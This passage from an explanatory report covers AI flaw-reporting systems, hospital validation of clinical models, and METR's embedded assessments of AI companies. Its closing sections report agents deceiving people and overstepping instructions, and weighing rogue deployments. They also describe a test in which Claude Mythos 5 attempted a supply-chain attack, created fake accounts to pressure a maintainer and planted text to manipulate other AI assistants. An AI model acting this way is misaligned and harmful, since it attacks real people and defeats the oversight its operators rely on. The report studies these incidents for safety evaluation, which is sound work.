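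At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. National magazines covered these accounts, but no comparably quick fix followed. The problem was harder to solve because it did not come from one update. Dai and colleagues suspect that the format of the accounts also mattered, because long personal stories are easier to treat as isolated cases than thousands of similar posts are.

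Reports of a failure may never spread if it affects only a small group or looks dull in a screenshot. Someone who finds such a failure needs another way to tell the developer.

### Filing a report through FLARE-AI

Many organisations accept reports of AI failures, but each has its own form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. The forms ranged from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on the one from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Even experienced researchers often did not know where to send a report, and anyone whose finding affected several companies' models had to fill in several forms.

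FLARE-AI is a single open-source form for reporting any AI flaw, whether or not the flaw has hurt anyone. It is meant to send reports to existing reporting systems. Longpre and colleagues developed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Suppose a pharmacist finds that a chatbot miscalculates children's doses whenever the child's weight is in pounds. The reporting form opens with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The pharmacist answers no to all three, so this is a hazard report. If the first answer were yes, it would be an incident report. If only the second were yes, it would be a vulnerability report. If the third were yes, the form would stop the submission and direct the pharmacist to the proper authorities, because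 possessing or sending such material can be a crime.

The full form can have up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. The most useful optional details are those a developer needs to reproduce the fault: the exact model version, whether the pharmacist used the website or another company's app, the steps that trigger the error, and a record of the conversation. Developers also want to know whether the finding is already public, since that affects how urgently they have to act, but most existing forms don't include this question.

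The pharmacist can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of companies, security agencies and databases. The form suggests recipients based on the model named in the report and produces a file that the recipients' software can read. The developer then has to confirm the error, decide whether it matters and change the model, but FLARE-AI cannot force the developer to do any of this.

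With FLARE-AI, a reporter makes one submission instead of filling in duplicate forms. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, which protects reporters' privacy and gives attackers no list of unfixed flaws to steal. But it also means that if 50 pharmacists report the same dosing error, the recipients have to work out that the reports describe the same error.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form produces more reports or quicker fixes.

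### Adding reports together

Dai and colleagues propose a system called aggregated individual reporting, in which anyone affected by a particular AI system can submit a report, including people who never use it, such as loan applicants rejected by a bank's algorithm. An administrator pools the reports over time, looks for patterns and acts when a pattern is strong enough. Fifty similar reports are more valuable than one because the repetition is evidence of a pattern. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

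The contents of a report depend on the harm the administrator is looking for. A report about a chatbot might be a transcript with the user's comments. For a lending algorithm, the applicant's demographic details may be enough. In one design, the administrator runs a statistical test after each report and raises an alarm once some group's share of complaints is too large to be chance. In another, a hospital system groups doctors' written comments on an AI note-taking tool by topic to find recurring errors, such as mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule.

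The closest working example is VAERS, the US system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. Its staff look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors first noticed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handles complaints about banks one at a time, sending each to the bank, which has to reply. Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or legislation that had come from the complaints as a whole. Academics have found troubling patterns in the same data, so the complaints contained useful information that the process was not designed to find.

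The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the model, or an outsider. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix it, but can also ignore or hide what the reports reveal. An organisation that uses a vendor's model, such as a hospital, can't change it but can warn its staff and press the vendor for a repair. An outside group can go to the press or the courts, but it knows little beyond the reports and may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that Dai and colleagues mention as a much-praised outside audit tool, no longer exists.

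### Why reports do not give a rate

A single report that someone can reproduce proves that a failure exists. Even thousands of reports don't show how often it happens, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = conversations × failure rate × share of failures that people report

An outsider sees only the number on the left. The developer also knows the number of conversations, but not how many failures went unreported.

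Users can report a much larger share of some kinds of failure than of others. Suppose a chatbot's users send in 60 reports of bad medical advice and 20 of insults. Nearly everyone notices an insult, so perhaps one in ten is reported. Most people can't recognise bad medical advice, so perhaps one case in a thousand is. The chatbot would then have given bad advice 60,000 times and insulted people 200 times. Bad advice would be 300 times as common as insults, even though users reported it only three times as often.

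Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. Reports may double because the model has got worse, because it has more users, or because people have read in a newspaper what to look for. Organised groups can also flood a system with complaints, as they sometimes do with online reviews. Some harms produce no reports at all. For example, a rejected loan applicant sees one decision and can't tell whether the bank would have approved a similar person of another race.

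Administrators can still draw some conclusions if they assume a limit on how much groups differ in their likelihood of reporting a harm. Suppose one group of applicants files three times as many complaints per person as another. If the first group is at most twice as likely to report a given harm, it must suffer that harm at least 1.5 times as often. This conclusion depends on the assumed limit, which the reports can't confirm. An administrator could test the limit by checking a random sample of cases, including ones that nobody complained about.

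A random sample is also needed to estimate how often an error occurs in everyday use, as in OpenAI's deployment simulations. User reports show the developer what to look for. Once users have reported the dosing error, the developer can write grading instructions for it and search its logs for conversations about children's medicines. An outsider could ask the model a few hundred similar dosing questions and publish how often it fails, but this would measure the failure rate on those questions, not in everyday use.

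### Terms of service and the proposed safe harbour

The pharmacist found the dosing error through ordinary use, but researchers who look for failures systematically often have to do things that AI companies prohibit. The companies' terms commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which researchers must try to do to test them. A company that detects the attempt can close the researcher's account, and the researcher may also worry about being sued. American copyright law adds another risk because it restricts breaking the technical locks on protected software, with only limited exemptions for research.

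Companies have good reasons for these rules. A researcher's request for help with a weapon looks the same as a criminal's, and if a company accepted "this is research" as an excuse, people who weren't researchers would soon use it too. Publishing a method of defeating safeguards before the company has a fix can do real damage, and Longpre and colleagues note that people post such methods on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. An AI model can also be harder to fix than ordinary software, because it may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, whereas a conventional security hole is either open or closed.

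The rules also protect companies from embarrassing findings, and a researcher can't easily tell why a company suspended an account. The rules are most likely to deter independent researchers without an employer's lawyers to defend them. People who plan to break the rules anyway have less to lose, because they can open another account.

Some companies invite testing through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, but they usually limit who can take part or which flaws qualify. Google's programme sorts attacks that use prompts into four categories and accepts only three. Anthropic's bounty for defeating its models' safety measures was open only to people the company invited when it launched. Many programmes cover conventional security holes but not bias or misinformation, so researchers studying those two problems get neither payment nor clear permission.

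A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who break certain rules in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), whose authors include several of FLARE-AI's designers, proposed one with two parts. The legal part would commit companies not to sue researchers who test models in the public interest and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. The technical part would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, because a researcher who loses access mid-study can't finish it, even if nobody sues.

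The hard part is deciding who counts as acting in good faith. If the company decides, it can favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. The 2024 proposal would have independent reviewers assess applications instead, which also addresses the worry that criminals would pose as researchers. But vetting takes time, so it would do little for a user who happens to find a failure and wants to investigate it that evening. Clear published rules would help that user more. They could require people to test only through their own accounts, leave other people's data alone and give the company time to fix a dangerous flaw before they publish it.

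People will still disagree about what counts as a flaw. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, the organisers of one exercise gave participants a document describing what a model was meant to do and its limits. Participants had to support each report with statistical evidence instead of a single striking example, and an independent panel settled disagreements. If a company publishes similar documents, researchers can more easily show that a result is a genuine failure, and the company will find it harder to dismiss the result as misuse.

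A company's promise binds only that company. It can't stop a prosecutor, or a third party whose data a test exposes, from taking legal action. Nor can it legalize generating or keeping child sexual abuse material, even to prove that a model produces it. Only legislation could provide that protection, and lawmakers would have to define good-faith research narrowly enough that offenders could not use it as a defence.

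## How deployers check the models they buy

A hospital that runs a model on its patients later finds out what happened to them, whereas most chatbot users never learn whether an answer was right. The hospital can therefore compare the model's predictions with the outcomes and check whether the vendor's advertised accuracy holds on its own wards.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient is developing it. Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, offered hospitals a model that gave each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which was a statistical formula, not a language model.

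In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospitals. They counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

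The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, compared with 15 if they had picked patients at random.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to how Epic defined a case. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not call Epic's analysis wrong,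 but Epic's figure did not measure how well the tool warns of sepsis that doctors have not yet noticed, which is what a hospital mainly needs.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid-response team and had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers treated the same 183 patients as a sign of weakness, because they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases. The hospital would have received about 38 alerts for each of them.

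Tests elsewhere gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from outside tests that range from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

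A 2024 study supported the explanation about timing. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the model's data reflected doctors' own suspicions, in which case its predictions partly repeated what doctors already thought.

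### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that used the international consensus definition of sepsis. The company says it began this work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review). If so, the study did not prompt the revision, though it may have influenced its later stages.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Each system had first tuned the model to its own past patients. The researchers set a separate alert threshold for each system so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

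| Health system | Threshold needed | AUC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

This time the outside test broadly confirmed the vendor's claim. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own three test sites, and the new version beat the old one at all four health systems.

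A hospital still could not have learned from Epic's AUC how well the model would work on its own wards. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases it caught at 14. Even at 14, 87% of Michigan's alerts were false.

The last column of the table shows another local difference. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without one. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases, not 60%. A hospital that does blood counts faster would miss fewer cases this way.

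The model was already sending alerts during the test, which may have made it look more accurate than it was. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

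### Testing a language model on a hospital's own patients

Epic also sells a tool in which a language model summarises a patient's stay for the discharge letter. The university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, tested the tool before its doctors began using it. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's summaries with physicians' own for 292 patients who went home in one week of April 2025. Two doctors from a panel of eight rated each pair without knowing which summary the model had written. Epic had chosen the model, GPT-4o, and kept the exact wording of its instructions secret, so the hospital could not adjust the tool it was testing.

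The physicians' summaries and the model's had the same median score, 14 out of 15, so a hospital that looked only at the median would not have known about the model's worst summaries. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the model's. They both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'. Twenty of the model's summaries scored very low for completeness, and half of those left out the course of the illness.

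The reviewers noticed no invented facts, but they did not have the patients' full records, so they could spot contradictions and medically implausible statements but not believable false ones. Even if they had missed nothing, the true rate of summaries with invented facts could still be about 1%, because they checked only 292. The sample may also have been unusual, because only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged that week had a finished letter to compare with.

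Reviewers who could read the records found false statements in an earlier version of the tool. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), junior doctors at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. They changed 31.5% of the text in the model's summaries and 44.8% in the physicians'.

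Senior doctors then read the records and compared the edited versions. In 26% of 200 comparisons they judged the physician's version freer of false statements, and in 9.5% the model's. Most of the differences were slight, but hurried human checkers had evidently missed some errors. The hospital has since worked with Epic to add links from each statement to the notes behind it, so that doctors can check facts faster. Epic employs at least one of the study's authors, which may have made that cooperation easier but also makes the study less independent than Groningen's.

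A deployer can also check a model after it goes into use. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 patient records from 16 clinics in Kenya, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 other cases, its advice led clinicians to remove a risk from their original notes. A clinic needs both counts to judge the tool, but they don't show whether the harms were more serious than the risks removed.

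### Predicting which answers will be wrong

A hospital can learn from local validation how often a model fails, but not which answers to distrust. An assessor is a second model that estimates how likely the main model is to answer a question correctly, before the main model answers it. Staff can then handle the questions the main model will probably get wrong. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores models and assessors in pairs.

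An assessor learns from questions that the main model has already answered, each marked right or wrong. The simplest assessors use only the text of the question, so a deployer can build one without access to the model's internals. A hospital that has validated a model already has the data it needs to build one.

In a made-up example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 750 right. An assessor has ranked the questions by the model's predicted chance of answering correctly, and the deployer can refuse as many of the lowest-ranked ones as it likes.

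| Questions refused | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 0 |
| 200 | 800 | 155 | 19% | 105 |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 300 |
| 800 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 560 |

Refusing 500 questions at random would have left the error rate at 25%, so the assessor is useful. But reducing errors to 5% would require sending four-fifths of the questions to staff, including 560 that the model would have answered correctly.

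How many questions a model should refuse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, answering every question gives a total score of -250, while refusing 500 gives 250. Refusing 800 gives only 150, because the model also refuses too many questions it would have answered correctly.

Pacchiardi and colleagues pair a model with an assessor that predicts when the model will fail, and measure the share of questions the pair can answer while keeping errors below a chosen limit. A less accurate model can score higher on this measure if its failures are easier to predict. In their illustration, a model that is right 50% of the time scores higher than one that is right 66% of the time when the limit is 10% or lower, because its assessor is much better at identifying failures.

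Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 assessors for each of 41 language models on exam questions in many subjects. Most of these assessors were close to guessing, and the best had AUCs near 0.7, compared with 0.73 for the invented assessor in the table. When the limit on errors was 20%, the best pairs of model and assessor could answer a good share of the questions, partly because the best model was right 75% of the time without an assessor. The share fell sharply at a 10% limit, and below 5% it was close to zero for every pair. A hospital that can accept very few errors would therefore have to refuse nearly every question.

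The assessors did even worse on a different set of reasoning problems, so a deployer should train an assessor on the kind of question it will use the model for. The best pair made its most confident mistakes on short questions, many of which looked easy, so people would probably have trusted the model on those too.

### Forecasting from a model's reasoning

An assessor makes its estimate before the model answers. Once a reasoning model has answered, a deployer may also be able to learn something from its chain of thought. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained Behavior Forecasters to predict from a single run how likely a model is to give the same answer if asked again. The forecasters also predict how much each part of the input mattered, measured by how often the answer changes when that part is missing.

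Levy and colleagues ran the target model ten times on each question to see how often it repeated its answer. They then removed one part of the question at a time, such as a piece of evidence about a factual claim, and ran the model ten more times on each shortened version. The forecaster, which began as a copy of the target model, learned to predict these results from the question and the model's reasoning and answer in a single run.

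They compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning and did the same forecasting task without being trained on it. The table shows the rank correlation between forecasts and results.

| Target model | What is forecast | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Repeating the answer | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Which parts mattered | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
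| Qwen3.5-2B | Repeating the answer | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Which parts mattered | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |

The forecaster had a large advantage in predicting when OLMo would repeat its answers, but a small one in predicting which parts of the input mattered to OLMo. On factual claims, Claude predicted repeated answers slightly better than the forecaster (0.607 against 0.580). None of the three predicted them well on maths problems, where the forecaster scored 0.14. GPT-5.4 and Claude saw no past results from OLMo, so they might have done better with some examples. Still, the comparison shows that the reasoning contains information that even a strong model misses without training.

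Each forecast took less than one ten-thousandth of the computing power that Levy and colleagues estimated for GPT-5.4 or Claude, not counting the computing power used to prepare the forecaster. Training took less than a day on four high-end chips, but producing the training data took a great many runs of the target model. The test questions averaged 58 removable parts, which means almost 600 runs per question. At that rate, the full set of 5,628 questions would have needed about 3 million runs. The method therefore makes sense only for a deployer that will make very many forecasts.

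Most deployers can't use it, because they would need the target model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its full reasoning. Groningen had neither for GPT-4o. Forecasters that started from random weights or never saw the reasoning did worse on both tasks.

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers is in a better position to check it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes one such hospital, in Brussels, which gave 28 physicians an assistant built on Qwen3-235B. That model has more than 30 times as many parameters as the larger of the two that Levy and colleagues studied, and nobody has shown that the method works as well at that size.

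The Brussels hospital would also need training data from its own work. Forecasters trained on two of the three sets of questions predicted repeated answers poorly on the third without further training, with correlations from 0.005 to 0.242. Even a perfect forecast would not show that an answer was correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. The hospital could use the forecasts to send unstable answers to a person and point that person to the evidence the answer depended on.

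### What deployers publish and what the law requires

A deployer can count failures that users never reported, but it has few reasons to publish what it finds. A hospital that published a bad result would show patients and their lawyers that it had relied on a faulty product, and might damage relations with a vendor whose software is expensive to replace. Publishing a good result would mostly help other hospitals, which would benefit from the test without paying for it.

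The studies from Michigan, Groningen and New York all came from university hospitals, where publishing papers helps researchers' careers. A bank or a small community hospital doesn't have that incentive to publish, though some employers must publish audits of their hiring tools. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, so many hospitals may have nothing to publish.

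Other deployers may not act on published findings. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used Epic's original sepsis model and 95 used the new one, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on organisations that use high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems for hiring or lending. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. A deployer with reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents to them.

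Article 26 does not require a deployer to measure the system's accuracy on its own cases, publish the results or warn other deployers. The article probably would not have applied to Groningen's tool. Mehri and colleagues write that the tool is not a medical device under European rules, because it helps with paperwork rather than diagnosis or treatment.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for regulated products. A deployer should therefore take its deadline from the latest consolidated text of the Act.

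## Evaluators who work inside AI companies

AI companies' staff use unreleased models to write code and do research. A hospital can test an AI product it has bought, but outsiders can test these unreleased models only with the company's cooperation. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and have access similar to its staff's, get the most cooperation.

### METR's pilot with four companies

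In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and to their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving.

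METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR drew on this material to write a public report on all four companies, published on 19 May. It sent them a draft a week earlier to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor changes in response to their comments.

METR mainly examined whether the agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

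To judge what the AI agents were capable of, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that, when progress was easy to check, could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

To assess agents' motives, METR relied mostly on real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately, and on cheating in its own tests. It put little weight on benchmarks of misbehaviour or on staged demonstrations. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The evidence on opportunity showed that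 the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. Part of that evidence came from a researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

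METR also forecast that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which could test this. But METR gave no probability and set no threshold for "substantially", so it would have to decide for itself how large a change counts. The forecast also implies that the reassuring half of the conclusion was becoming out of date when it was published, two months after the assessment window closed.

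### Why METR assessed companies and not releases

Most outside testing takes place shortly before a company releases a model. For risks from misalignment, METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than these tests. An agent can do damage inside a company before it is released, or even if it never is, so a test timed to the release would come too late. The risk also depends on how the company uses and supervises its agents, which a test of one model does not cover.

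The drawback is that a company can change its models several times between assessments. In the six months after the pilot, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. METR still tests individual models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the companies could remove

METR's pilot agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, because it previously had to submit some of its reports for approval. Each company could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself.

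METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions, but readers have to trust METR on this.

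Any company could also leave the pilot silently any time before approving the use of its information. The public therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. A company that expected an unflattering result would have had the most reason to leave, so an assessment on these terms could make the industry look safer than it is.

METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it says this affected its decisions. One reader commented that the dependence is greater on the evaluator's side. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusion. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a bank choosing a supplier could not tell from the report which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

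METR raised most of these criticisms itself, which gives readers some basis for discounting the findings. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

In its next large assessment, METR examined one company, Anthropic, in more depth to find out how much AI was accelerating its research. Nobody could learn this by sending messages to a model. The answer affects predictions about future models, because a forecast based on the old pace of research will be too low if that pace has doubled.

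Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news account of the assessment, describes how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

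The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises a model's general ability in a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since then.

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
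| Anthropic's models, alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace. METR offers two explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

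METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. That figure is much less certain than the acceleration itself. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

Access to unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. The scores of those models also make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

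### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic again had the right to redact any non-public information, but this time METR had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

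Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is reasonable, since competitors would value details of how a company trains its best models. But according to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help others judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another group of experts might draw different conclusions from that evidence if they could see it.

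Inside access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public report would have been more informative if it had said that the pace had roughly doubled.

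The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February, judging in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). METR has evidently been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public despite depending on its cooperation.

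### A government test that reached real people

The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests and keeps the records, so it does not need to ask companies for transcripts. One of those tests went badly wrong in July 2026.

The Institute had set several models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally available models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet.

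On 28 July, the Institute's security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team reviewed 122 runs of the challenge. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, which the Institute had tested in 43 runs.

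In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the person who maintains the project to approve it. It also left text meant to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer did not accept the code, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the Institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

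The Institute said that its own design choices had to some degree enabled the model's behaviour in its test. According to The Record, it also said the behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated.

### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas" and reasoned that they were simulated characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the attack was largely a factual mistake that clearer information might have prevented. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), conducted for the Institute, tested this explanation by replaying the attack with different information.

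The researchers used compaction, a standard process in which a model on a long task periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. To Mythos 5, the added information looked like something it had learned earlier in the task.

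The researchers had one copy of the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access responded to its actions, so nothing it did could affect anyone. The researchers asked another copy directly whether the maintainer was real and whether an attack would be within the test's scope.

It took about four edits, on average, for Mythos 5 to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every sample.

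When the researchers then added a section to the summary that said not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but it was clearly well below the rate without the prohibition. The direct order changed the model's behavior far more than evidence about who would be hurt did. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such orders would usually come from the developer or the user rather than from a summary the model had written itself, so the test may understate how well a normal instruction would work.

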